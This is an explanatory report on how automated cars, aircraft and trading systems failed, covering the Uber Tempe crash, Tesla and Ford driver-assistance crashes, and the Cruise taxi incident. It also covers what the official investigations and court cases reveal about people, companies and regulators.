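# Failures of automated cars, aircraft and trading systems, and what they teach about integrating AI with people and organisations

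## How people and automation share the work, and how failures are investigated

Automated cars, aircraft and trading systems do work that drivers, pilots and traders once did by hand, and some of their failures have been disastrous. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour. In each case investigators found faults in both the software and the company that built or ran it. After the Tempe and 737 MAX crashes, they also criticised regulators.

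Researchers use the term socio-technical system for a technology together with the people, procedures, organisations and rules it depends on. A supermarket self-checkout is a small example. The machine scans and weighs the goods, shoppers bag them, and an attendant clears alerts and checks the age of anyone buying alcohol. Suppose the manager gives one attendant twelve machines on a Saturday, and most of the alerts are false. The attendant soon clears them without looking, and a fourteen-year-old walks out with a bottle of wine. The scanner worked, and most people would have acted as the attendant did under that load. An inquiry into only the machine or only the attendant would miss the cause, which was the combination of false alarms, staffing and store rules.

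### What the automation does and what it leaves to people

Driver assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, Nissan's ProPilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist steer the car and control its speed, while a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, warned that such brand names can add to public confusion about how much the cars can do. The warning appears in its report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

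An automated driving system does the whole driving task within stated limits. Unlike with driver assistance, nobody in the car needs to watch the road while the system is within those limits. Companies testing such a system usually still employ a safety driver to monitor the vehicle and take over when it makes a mistake. Driverless taxis have no safety driver, but staff provide remote assistance by answering queries from the vehicle or suggesting a path, without steering it directly.

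An aircraft autopilot holds or follows what the crew selects, such as an altitude, a heading, a speed or a stored route. The pilots choose the mode, check that the aircraft is doing what they expect, and fly by hand when the autopilot disconnects. Many modern airliners also have flight-envelope protection, a separate function in the flight controls that works during manual flight too. It limits the pilots' commands so that, for example, pulling the stick fully back does not stall the wing. Both functions depend on sensors. When the sensors give conflicting readings, the computers may disconnect the autopilot and turn off some of the protections at the same time, so the pilots have to fly by hand while their instruments are less reliable than usual.

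A trading algorithm determines when, where and how much to buy or sell, based on prices, volumes and the time. One common type, the order router, splits a customer's large order into pieces and sends them to different exchanges. People write the strategy, test it, set limits on size and loss, and can switch it off. They cannot approve each order because the program may send thousands a second. People therefore make most of their judgements before trading starts, and a mistake made then continues to affect trades until somebody recognises it.

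### Levels of driving automation

Only the car industry has a widely used scale for describing how people and automation share the work. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle and aerospace engineers, defines it in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system cannot continue | Conditions |
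|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who must be ready | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
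| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Driver assistance as defined above, where the system controls both steering and speed, is Level 2, although SAE International uses the term "driver assistance" for Level 1. Automated driving systems are Levels 3 to 5. Level 3 is unusual because the person may stop watching the road but must still respond to a request to take over.

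The last column refers to the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the maker designed the system for. According to the NTSB, Uber limited its tests around Tempe to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow. The software would not engage off the mapped routes, but the safety driver had to judge the weather. Under SAE International's definitions, Level 3 and Level 4 systems enforce their own limits, while Level 1 and Level 2 systems need not. A driver may therefore be able to switch on a Level 1 or Level 2 system on a road it wasn't designed for.

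A level means little without the domain in which the system is designed to operate. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, as SAE International points out, while a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. The manufacturer assigns the level to state what it intends the system to do, and no set of tests can conclusively verify it. The NTSB could therefore describe Uber's car as Level 4 in intent even though a safety driver sat in it. A driver who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still expected to take over. The scale defines what the person and the system are each supposed to do, but finding out whether people can do their part requires empirical study.

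Journalists and some legislators call many of these vehicles "autonomous", but SAE International avoids the word. Roboticists have long reserved it for systems that can make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, which excludes a car that relies on outside communication for important functions. Lawyers use autonomy to mean self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving systems run algorithms and follow their users' commands. Driver assistance meets neither definition. Driverless taxis come closer, but they also rely on people. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, describes a motorist stuck among 20 Cruise taxis that had lost contact with their remote operations centre. SAE's own standard began with common technical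 terms and only later expanded to recognise human roles, according to a tenth-anniversary history, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024).

"Autonomous" describes aircraft and trading systems no better than it describes cars. An autopilot follows the settings the crew has selected, and a trading algorithm spends a firm's money within limits the firm has set.

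### Learned software and fixed rules

Some of these systems use machine learning, in which engineers train a model on examples instead of writing rules for its behaviour. The main case is perception in cars, where the software interprets a scene with neural networks trained on images labelled "car" or "pedestrian", for example. Nobody can list in advance all the ways this software may fail, as the former NHTSA adviser argues in IEEE Spectrum. The same car may behave differently on the same street at different hours, possibly because the sun has moved. If a fleet moves to a city with unfamiliar buses, it can get worse at recognising buses even though nobody has changed the code.

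MCAS, the 737 MAX flight-control function that moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down without pilot input, used no machine learning, and neither did Knight Capital's order router. Both followed fixed rules that engineers had written, and an engineer with the code and the right test inputs could have worked out beforehand what each would do. Automated cars combine machine learning with fixed rules. Uber supplemented its perception software with a fixed rule that held back braking for one second after the system detected an emergency. The company told the NTSB it did this because it was worried about false alarms.

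The difference limits what anyone can infer about AI. MCAS and Knight Capital provide evidence about the arrangements around a machine, including who tested it, who knew it existed, and who could stop it and how fast, but not about how learned models fail or how often. It seems reasonable to expect that companies that lost track of readable rules will have at least as much trouble with models that nobody can fully read, but this is an argument from analogy. The car cases present a second difficulty, because a wrong label from a learned component may do no harm until a badly chosen rule acts on it.

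The adviser also says that the AI in cars rests on the same principles as large language models. Both learn statistical patterns from data, but labelling a pedestrian and writing a paragraph are different tasks, with different errors and different people checking them. The similarity is a reason to study the record of automated cars, but it is not enough to predict what language models will do.

### Who investigates, and for what purpose

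Most of what the public knows about these failures comes from official bodies, and each of them publishes what its own job requires.

Transport safety boards look for causes so that others can prevent a repeat. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to establish the facts, determine "one or more probable causes" and issue recommendations. The board assigns no fault, and when a crash turns out to be a crime, local police or the FBI take the lead, as the agency explains in *The Investigative Process*. The NTSB says it is separate from the Department of Transportation because it often has to examine whether a regulator in that department helped to cause the accident. But the board cannot order the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an airline or a manufacturer to adopt a recommendation, as Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations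 Work* notes.

Congress has charged the NTSB with investigating every US civil aviation accident but only "significant events" on roads and in other modes of transport. The agency's counts differ. One page gives about 1,200 aviation cases and 60 others a year, while another, *The Party System*, gives about 2,000 and 500. By either count, the NTSB investigates only a tiny, hand-picked share of road crashes. These cases can show how a new kind of failure works, but they are not a sound basis for calculating crash rates.

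With about 400 employees, the NTSB borrows expertise from the companies involved. Under the party system, a manufacturer or operator supplies technical specialists, who help to gather facts and check the factual reports for accuracy. Lawyers may not take part. The companies are excluded from the analysis, though they may submit their own proposed findings. The NTSB publishes the factual reports and these submissions in a public docket, typically with the transcript of any hearing, at which witnesses testify under oath, so outsiders can check much of the reasoning. One重要 weakness is that investigators learn about proprietary software largely from its maker. After the Tempe crash, Uber supplied both the recorded data and the playback of what the sensors had registered. *Safety in the Skies*, a review of the NTSB's aviation work by the research organisation RAND, recommended strengthening the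 party process.

Another limit is how long investigations take. The NTSB aims to finish within 12 to 24 months. In aviation, the international rules known as Annex 13 call for reports to be published within 12 months if possible, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA). IFALPA complained in April 2026 that late, incomplete or unpublished reports deprive the industry of safety insights.

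Defect regulators investigate a narrower question, which is whether a product has a fault that its maker must fix. NHTSA can force a recall, the formal remedy for a vehicle safety defect, and the recall is now often a software update. The FAA can require modifications to aircraft or ground a type. NHTSA's files concern fleets more than single crashes. For example, IEEE Spectrum reported that in May 2022 NHTSA wrote to Tesla about 758 complaints of cars braking for no apparent reason. Such files are good evidence that a problem recurs, but they usually contain much less about why a company designed the product that way, because a recall does not depend on the reason.

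The US Securities and Exchange Commission can fine a firm for breaking its rules, and it publishes an order setting out the facts behind its finding. Firms have often settled without admitting or denying the findings, so a court may never have tested them. The order may also omit details that don't bear on the violation, such as how staff understood their own software. US markets have no standing equivalent of the NTSB, although regulators' staff have written fact-finding reports on some market-wide breakdowns.

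Courts decide who must pay or who is guilty. Litigants can demand internal emails and cross-examine witnesses. In AOPA's *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, an aviation lawyer says that in most of his cases the lawyers have more time and resources than the NTSB had. But many cases settle, and much of the evidence then stays private. Congress has tried to keep safety investigations separate from lawsuits by barring NTSB reports from civil suits for damages. If the reports could decide lawsuits, engineers would have a strong reason to say less to investigators. Judges have still admitted factual portions of official investigations, while excluding witness statements inside them as hearsay, according to CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court*.

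### Probable cause and contributing factors

An NTSB report ends with a formal statement of the accident's probable cause, followed by the contributing factors. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB named as the probable cause the safety driver's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Someone who reads only the probable cause would miss the roles of the company and the state.

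IFALPA's *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) quotes the definitions in the International Civil Aviation Organization's Annex 13. Causes are actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and contributing factors are those whose absence would have made it less probable or less severe. Neither term implies fault. The two are hard to separate because almost anything that led to an accident would also, if absent, have made it less likely. Sorting factors into the two lists therefore takes judgement, and at the NTSB five presidential appointees vote on the result.

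IFALPA wants to drop the word "cause", which it says over-simplifies, and keep only contributing factors. RAND asked the NTSB for "a more expansive statement of causation". A short probable cause is practical, because an unranked list of fifteen factors doesn't show a busy regulator where to start. But the pilots have a point, as a common misreading of road statistics shows. Advocates of automated cars often claim that drivers cause 94 percent of crashes. The figure comes from NHTSA, which, as IEEE Spectrum recalls, cautioned in the same document that the driver's error was "the last event in the crash causal chain" and should not be read as the cause. Safety drivers, pilots and traders are also at the end of the chain, so anyone who looks for the last thing to go wrong will usually find an error by one of them.

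### What each kind of evidence can answer

Investigators can reconstruct how one accident happened, sometimes to the tenth of a second, but they cannot establish from it how common such accidents are or whether the same people would have done better without the automation. To study the second question, researchers put volunteers in simulators or on test tracks and change one thing at a time. This lets them test whether reliable automation itself makes people stop watching, although people in a simulator know they are not in danger and may behave differently. Statistics from roads, airlines and markets can help show how common accidents are and whether automation prevents more harm than it causes, provided that reporting is complete and the comparison is fair.

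Interviews and surveys can show how people work on ordinary days, when nothing crashes, including the shortcuts they take. Accident theories are proposed explanations for why failures in unrelated industries look alike, and they need to be tested on cases other than those used to develop them. The record after a fix helps to check the diagnosis, because removing a real cause should change what happens next. Comparisons across sectors, and with newer AI systems, help investigators judge how far a lesson from one machine applies to another.

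## Investigations of cars with a supervising driver

Uber's test car in Tempe recorded what its software detected, and a camera inside filmed the safety driver. Investigators could therefore reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in detail and then look for the company decisions behind it. Tesla, Ford and Xiaomi rely on ordinary owners to supervise the car, much as Uber relied on its employee, and all three makes have had fatal crashes under this arrangement.

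### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue, well away from any crosswalk. A modified Volvo XC90 belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was approaching at 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. Uber's automated driving system had been in control for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car.

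The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted its path from the usual goal of objects with that label and from the object's earlier positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary. Each time an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and started the prediction again.

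The NTSB built this timeline from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
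| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

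The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Even when it kept one label long enough to use her earlier positions, the label was "vehicle" or "bicycle", so it predicted that she would travel along the road while she was walking across it. A correct label might not have been enough either, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could sometimes predict a crossing from their movement if it kept the same label throughout.

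Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s², or by increasing its braking faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it began the one-second pause in braking that Uber called action suppression. During the pause, it checked the hazard and looked for another path without alerting the safety driver. If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits after the pause, it braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

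Vasquez looked down towards the centre console six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

About nineteen minutes earlier, the system had warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took the wheel three seconds later. This is only one response, but it suggests that an alert 5.6 seconds before impact might have given her enough time to respond, while an alert at 1.2 seconds probably would not have. However, a car that sounded an alert for every object it could not identify would have done so constantly.

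### What braking could have achieved

The idealised calculations below help to separate the effects of the different faults. They assume a dry, straight road, brakes that respond instantly and a car that is not already slowing.

The car was moving at 44.3 mph (19.8 m/s) when it first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet (107 metres) away. A car braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At 7 m/s² this gives 19.8² ÷ 14, or about 28 metres. The jerk limit increases this to about 41 metres, because the braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. That is still less than half the distance available. The car could have stopped within both of Uber's limits if it had started braking a little over two seconds before impact.

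By 1.2 seconds before impact it could no longer stop within those limits, but it could still have slowed down:

- Without the jerk limit, braking at 7 m/s² for 1.2 seconds removes 7 × 1.2 = 8.4 m/s, or about 19 mph. The car's speed falls from 43 mph to 24 mph.
- With the jerk limit, the loss is ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or about 8 mph. The car is still doing 35 mph.

The actual car was already slowing for a planned right turn, which is why it hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If Uber had removed the one-second wait but kept the jerk limit, the impact would have been only about 4 mph slower. The software had already failed to brake in the seconds before the wait, when gentle braking would have worked, although the wait has attracted much of the attention.

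An attentive driver could have done better, because a person can use the car's full brakes. Tempe police measured average braking of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. The NTSB reasoned that a driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the car left a bend, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and begin to respond. In a police test at the site, an officer driving the same car at night saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and expected to see somebody, which made the colleague easier to spot.

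The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was in control. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result. It assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and its pedestrian braking was specified only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

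### What Uber had decided beforehand

Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for switching off the Volvo system. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so each could misread the other's signals, and the Volvo's brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. These were real engineering problems, but the companies solved both before Uber returned to public roads nine months after the crash. The system Uber had used in place of Volvo's could not brake hard to soften an impact, as Volvo's could. The NTSB accepted that a developmental system would make mistakes and that pausing before a violent manoeuvre might be reasonable, but it criticised Uber for removing other protections at the same time.

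One of these protections was a second person in each car. Until the autumn of 2017, a colleague rode with the safety driver and recorded the system's errors on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who could spot a hazard or object to phone use.

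Uber could check on its drivers by watching recordings from cameras inside the cars, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely did so, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such checks identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones; Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. With so few checks, the company could not know how common the problem was. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

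The investigators' analysis of her final trip shows what regular checks might have revealed. She looked down towards the bottom of the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. On her first pass along the same stretch of N. Mill Avenue, one glance lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

Uber's test division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in safety management. This affected the software as well as supervision. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its safety drivers to expect jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. Its cars had driven the crash route about 50,000 times. Yet the software had no provision for a pedestrian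 who intended to cross away from a crosswalk, and nobody had the specific job of noticing that it omitted a hazard Uber trained its drivers to expect.

Uber's crash record would not have raised much alarm. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Regulators required little evidence of safety. Arizona required no application or safety plan. Under an order the governor signed on 1 March 2018, only companies testing with nobody in the car had to submit a written statement, so Uber submitted none. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, but it did not require them and published no evaluation of those it received. By the time of the NTSB report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.

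### The prosecution of the safety driver

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony that carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, the offence becomes a misdemeanour if she completes the probation. Because the case ended in a plea, no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's.

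What she was looking at remains in dispute. Prosecutors said she was streaming a television show on her phone, according to Fox 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment*. The streaming companies' data confirm that her account was playing a show throughout the trip. She told the NTSB that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log contains no interaction at that time. *Death By Uber 4*, a critique by the accident analyst Marc Green, reports that she said she was using the messaging app Slack for work. The phone was outside the camera's view, so investigators inferred what she was watching from the streaming data and the direction of her gaze. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but it cannot establish what she was looking at in each glance.

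Green regards the question as secondary. He agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis but calls its choice of probable cause astonishing. The board had cited decades of research showing that people monitor reliable automation badly, and called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It then named this predictable behaviour as the probable cause and listed the company that had set up the conditions for it as a contributor. Green suspects that investigators tend to reserve "probable cause" for whatever happened last. He adds that they applied even this rule inconsistently, since Herzberg's decision to cross also came in the last few seconds and she had more opportunity than Vasquez to avoid the collision.

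This criticism is persuasive where it concerns Uber. The company had months to add a second person, review recordings or restore the Volvo's brakes, and any of these could have protected Herzberg from a distracted driver. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, similarly blamed automation complacency both for Vasquez's behaviour and for Uber's decision to drop the second person because the tests were going well.

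Green is less convincing on what Vasquez could expect from the car. He treats it as a Level 3 system, which should ask the user to take over in good time, but Uber had told its safety drivers to watch continuously, keep their hands near the wheel and recognise emergencies for themselves. Vasquez also placed her phone in the console about 15 minutes before setting off, which is hard to describe only as attention fading during a dull task. The evidence supports holding her partly responsible, but not treating her as the main explanation. The outcome is close to what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

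### Tesla's Autopilot crashes

The NTSB had seen the same problem in a privately owned car before the Tempe crash. Near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing the highway. A Model 3 did the same at Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Neither the car nor the driver braked in either crash, and both drivers died. In Mountain View, California, in March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane into the space before an exit ramp and hit the barrier. The NTSB concluded that its driver, who also died, had probably been distracted by a game on his phone.

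The two Florida crashes happened outside the conditions for which Tesla had designed Autopilot. Its manuals recommended roads without cross traffic, but the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere, as the SAE definitions allow. After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that carmakers use software to restrict where such systems work, and it later listed Tesla's failure to do so as a contributing factor in the Delray Beach crash. Such limits could have prevented the Florida crashes but not the one in Mountain View, which took place on a freeway, where Tesla intended drivers to use Autopilot.

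All three involved weak monitoring of the driver. Tesla's cars measured force on the steering wheel to check whether drivers were attentive, but a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to find more effective ways to sense whether drivers were engaged, and most replied with plans. The NTSB again found inattention and overreliance on automation when it investigated a Tesla that hit a stationary fire engine in Culver City, California, in January 2018. Tesla did not issue a recall to strengthen its checks on Autopilot drivers until 2023.

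### The Benavides verdict

The NTSB could criticise Tesla in these investigations but could not make it pay damages. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay damages over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

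The jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded about $243 million against the company, including $200 million in punitive damages. This was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame and asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it.

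Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. It argues that McGee's recklessness, rather than a defect in the car, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in the autumn of 2026.

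Supporting Tesla, a trade association of manufacturers told the court that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the judges to void the award or at least limit the punitive part to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive damages discourage useful innovation (快科技, 2026, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*). Imposing only the limit could make the award much smaller without changing the finding that Tesla shared responsibility.

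### Ford's BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways, so the car cannot use steering force to judge whether they are paying attention. It monitors where they are looking instead. In theory this should fix the weakness investigators found in Tesla's cars. The NTSB examined two crashes from early 2024 in which a Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise on hit stationary vehicles at night, and announced its conclusions on 31 March 2026.

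In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver was probably looking at the navigation screen. Another motorist told investigators that neither the Honda's tail lights nor its hazard lights were working, according to WTOP's *Systems that allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel* (2026). Thirty seconds before the crash, the Ford had given its driver two alerts to watch the road. The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the driver's distraction and reliance on BlueCruise. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* (CarComplaints) reports that the NTSB said two other failures contributed: BlueCruise did not detect the Honda, and the emergency braking did not respond.

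In Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, a Mach-E doing 72 mph in a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit hit cars that had stopped after an earlier collision. Two men died. The NTSB found that the Mach-E's driver was drunk, was using her phone and was relying too much on BlueCruise. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still open in March 2026. This crash is weaker evidence about automation than the San Antonio crash, because a drunk, speeding driver might well have crashed without BlueCruise, but the system had kept driving at 27 mph over the limit.

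Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away in either crash. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that the NTSB found Ford's monitoring ineffective because it let glances away from the road go unnoticed. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the criticism, since every component can work as specified while the specification allows a driver to look away for too long. The NTSB called on Ford and federal regulators to improve driver monitoring, adopt stronger rules and require better crash data. US federal rules do not require such systems to record data during a crash, so manufacturers often cannot properly report crashes that happened while the systems were on.

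### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

Much less is publicly known about the crash of a Xiaomi SU7 electric car in Tongling, Anhui province, China, on 29 March 2025. Three people died, according to DonanımHaber's *Ölümlü Xiaomi kazasında rapor açıklandı*. Xiaomi said the car was travelling at 116 km/h in a driver-assistance mode called Navigate on Autopilot when its driver took over and tried to slow down. It then hit a concrete pole at 97 km/h. TRT World's *China's Xiaomi SU7 EV crash under investigation as company shares data* reports that the car was the standard version, which has no lidar.

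If those speeds are right, the driver had little time to brake effectively. Braking at 7 m/s², the rate used for Tempe, would reduce speed by 19 km/h in about three-quarters of a second, though gentler braking for longer would give the same result. This suggests the driver took over late, but it does not show whether the driver was inattentive, the system gave too little warning or the hazard appeared suddenly.

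These details come from the manufacturer. Chinese authorities do not usually publish accident reports or forensic findings, according to Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*, which covers a separate SU7 crash in Chengdu that October. In the Tongling case there was also a dispute over doors that would not open after the impact. If the doors trapped anyone, the driving software can explain the collision but not all of the deaths. Without a published investigation, the Tongling crash is a reason for concern about late takeovers in China but weak evidence of their cause.

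### The defence that drivers were warned

Ford says its systems "do not replace the driver's attention, judgment, and need to control the vehicle". Tesla says that carmakers do not "insure the world against harm" by reckless drivers. Both companies had told owners to keep watching the road, and they argue that a driver who ignores a clear instruction is responsible for the result.

This defence is sound for some crashes. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB concluded that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). NHTSA is also investigating the crash, as one of 46 special crash investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance or self-driving technology in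 the past decade. Those crashes seemed worth investigating, but the technology did not necessarily cause them all.

The Tempe crash is a harder test of the argument, because few car owners will ever receive as much warning as Vasquez did. She had completed three weeks of training, which for Uber's drivers included exercises with jaywalking pedestrians and instruction in the system's limits. Uber paid her to watch the road and could dismiss her for using a phone. If this did not keep her watching, a warning in an owner's manual is unlikely to be enough for other drivers. The driver in San Antonio received two alerts in the last minute before the crash and still did not brake. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told WTOP that people who can take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off driving too. Experiments that measure attention and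 takeover times test this more directly than crashes can.

A manufacturer's other statements can also weaken its warnings. Tesla named its system Autopilot, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed it was possibly better than a human driver. Both the name and the claim came up in a lawsuit over a Model S that hit a fire engine in California in February 2023, killing the car's driver and seriously injuring his brother. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria called the name misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go ahead, but dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed information. Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), so no jury decided whether the name had misled this driver. Tesla has added "Supervised" to the name of its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, after regulators and car experts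 complained that the old name was misleading.

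## Investigations of driverless taxis

People outside the car still affect what a driverless taxi does. Engineers decide beforehand how it should behave after a collision, remote staff respond to its requests for guidance, and managers decide whether to keep the fleet running when something goes wrong. The best-documented US cases involve Cruise, which General Motors owned, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

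### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco stepped into a crosswalk against the signal. She had crossed the lane of a Cruise taxi and reached the next lane when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her back into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching nearly 8 mph. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

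Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had handled the crash. The firm's report, which Cruise published in January 2024, came with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software had lost an accurate track of the woman just before the impact, placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and therefore classified the crash as a side collision. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after a side collision, because a car stopped in a busy lane is also a hazard. If the software had classified the crash correctly, the taxi would have stayed where it was. One of the taxi's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

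Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had happened and would have checked before driving on. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that pulling over is a poor default after a complicated crash, when the software may be wrong about what is around the car. He also thinks the taxi should have responded earlier to the danger developing in the next lane. Koopman's paper recommends engineering changes, which Quinn Emanuel and Exponent did not set out to do, but it relies on the evidence they chose to publish.

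### What Cruise told regulators

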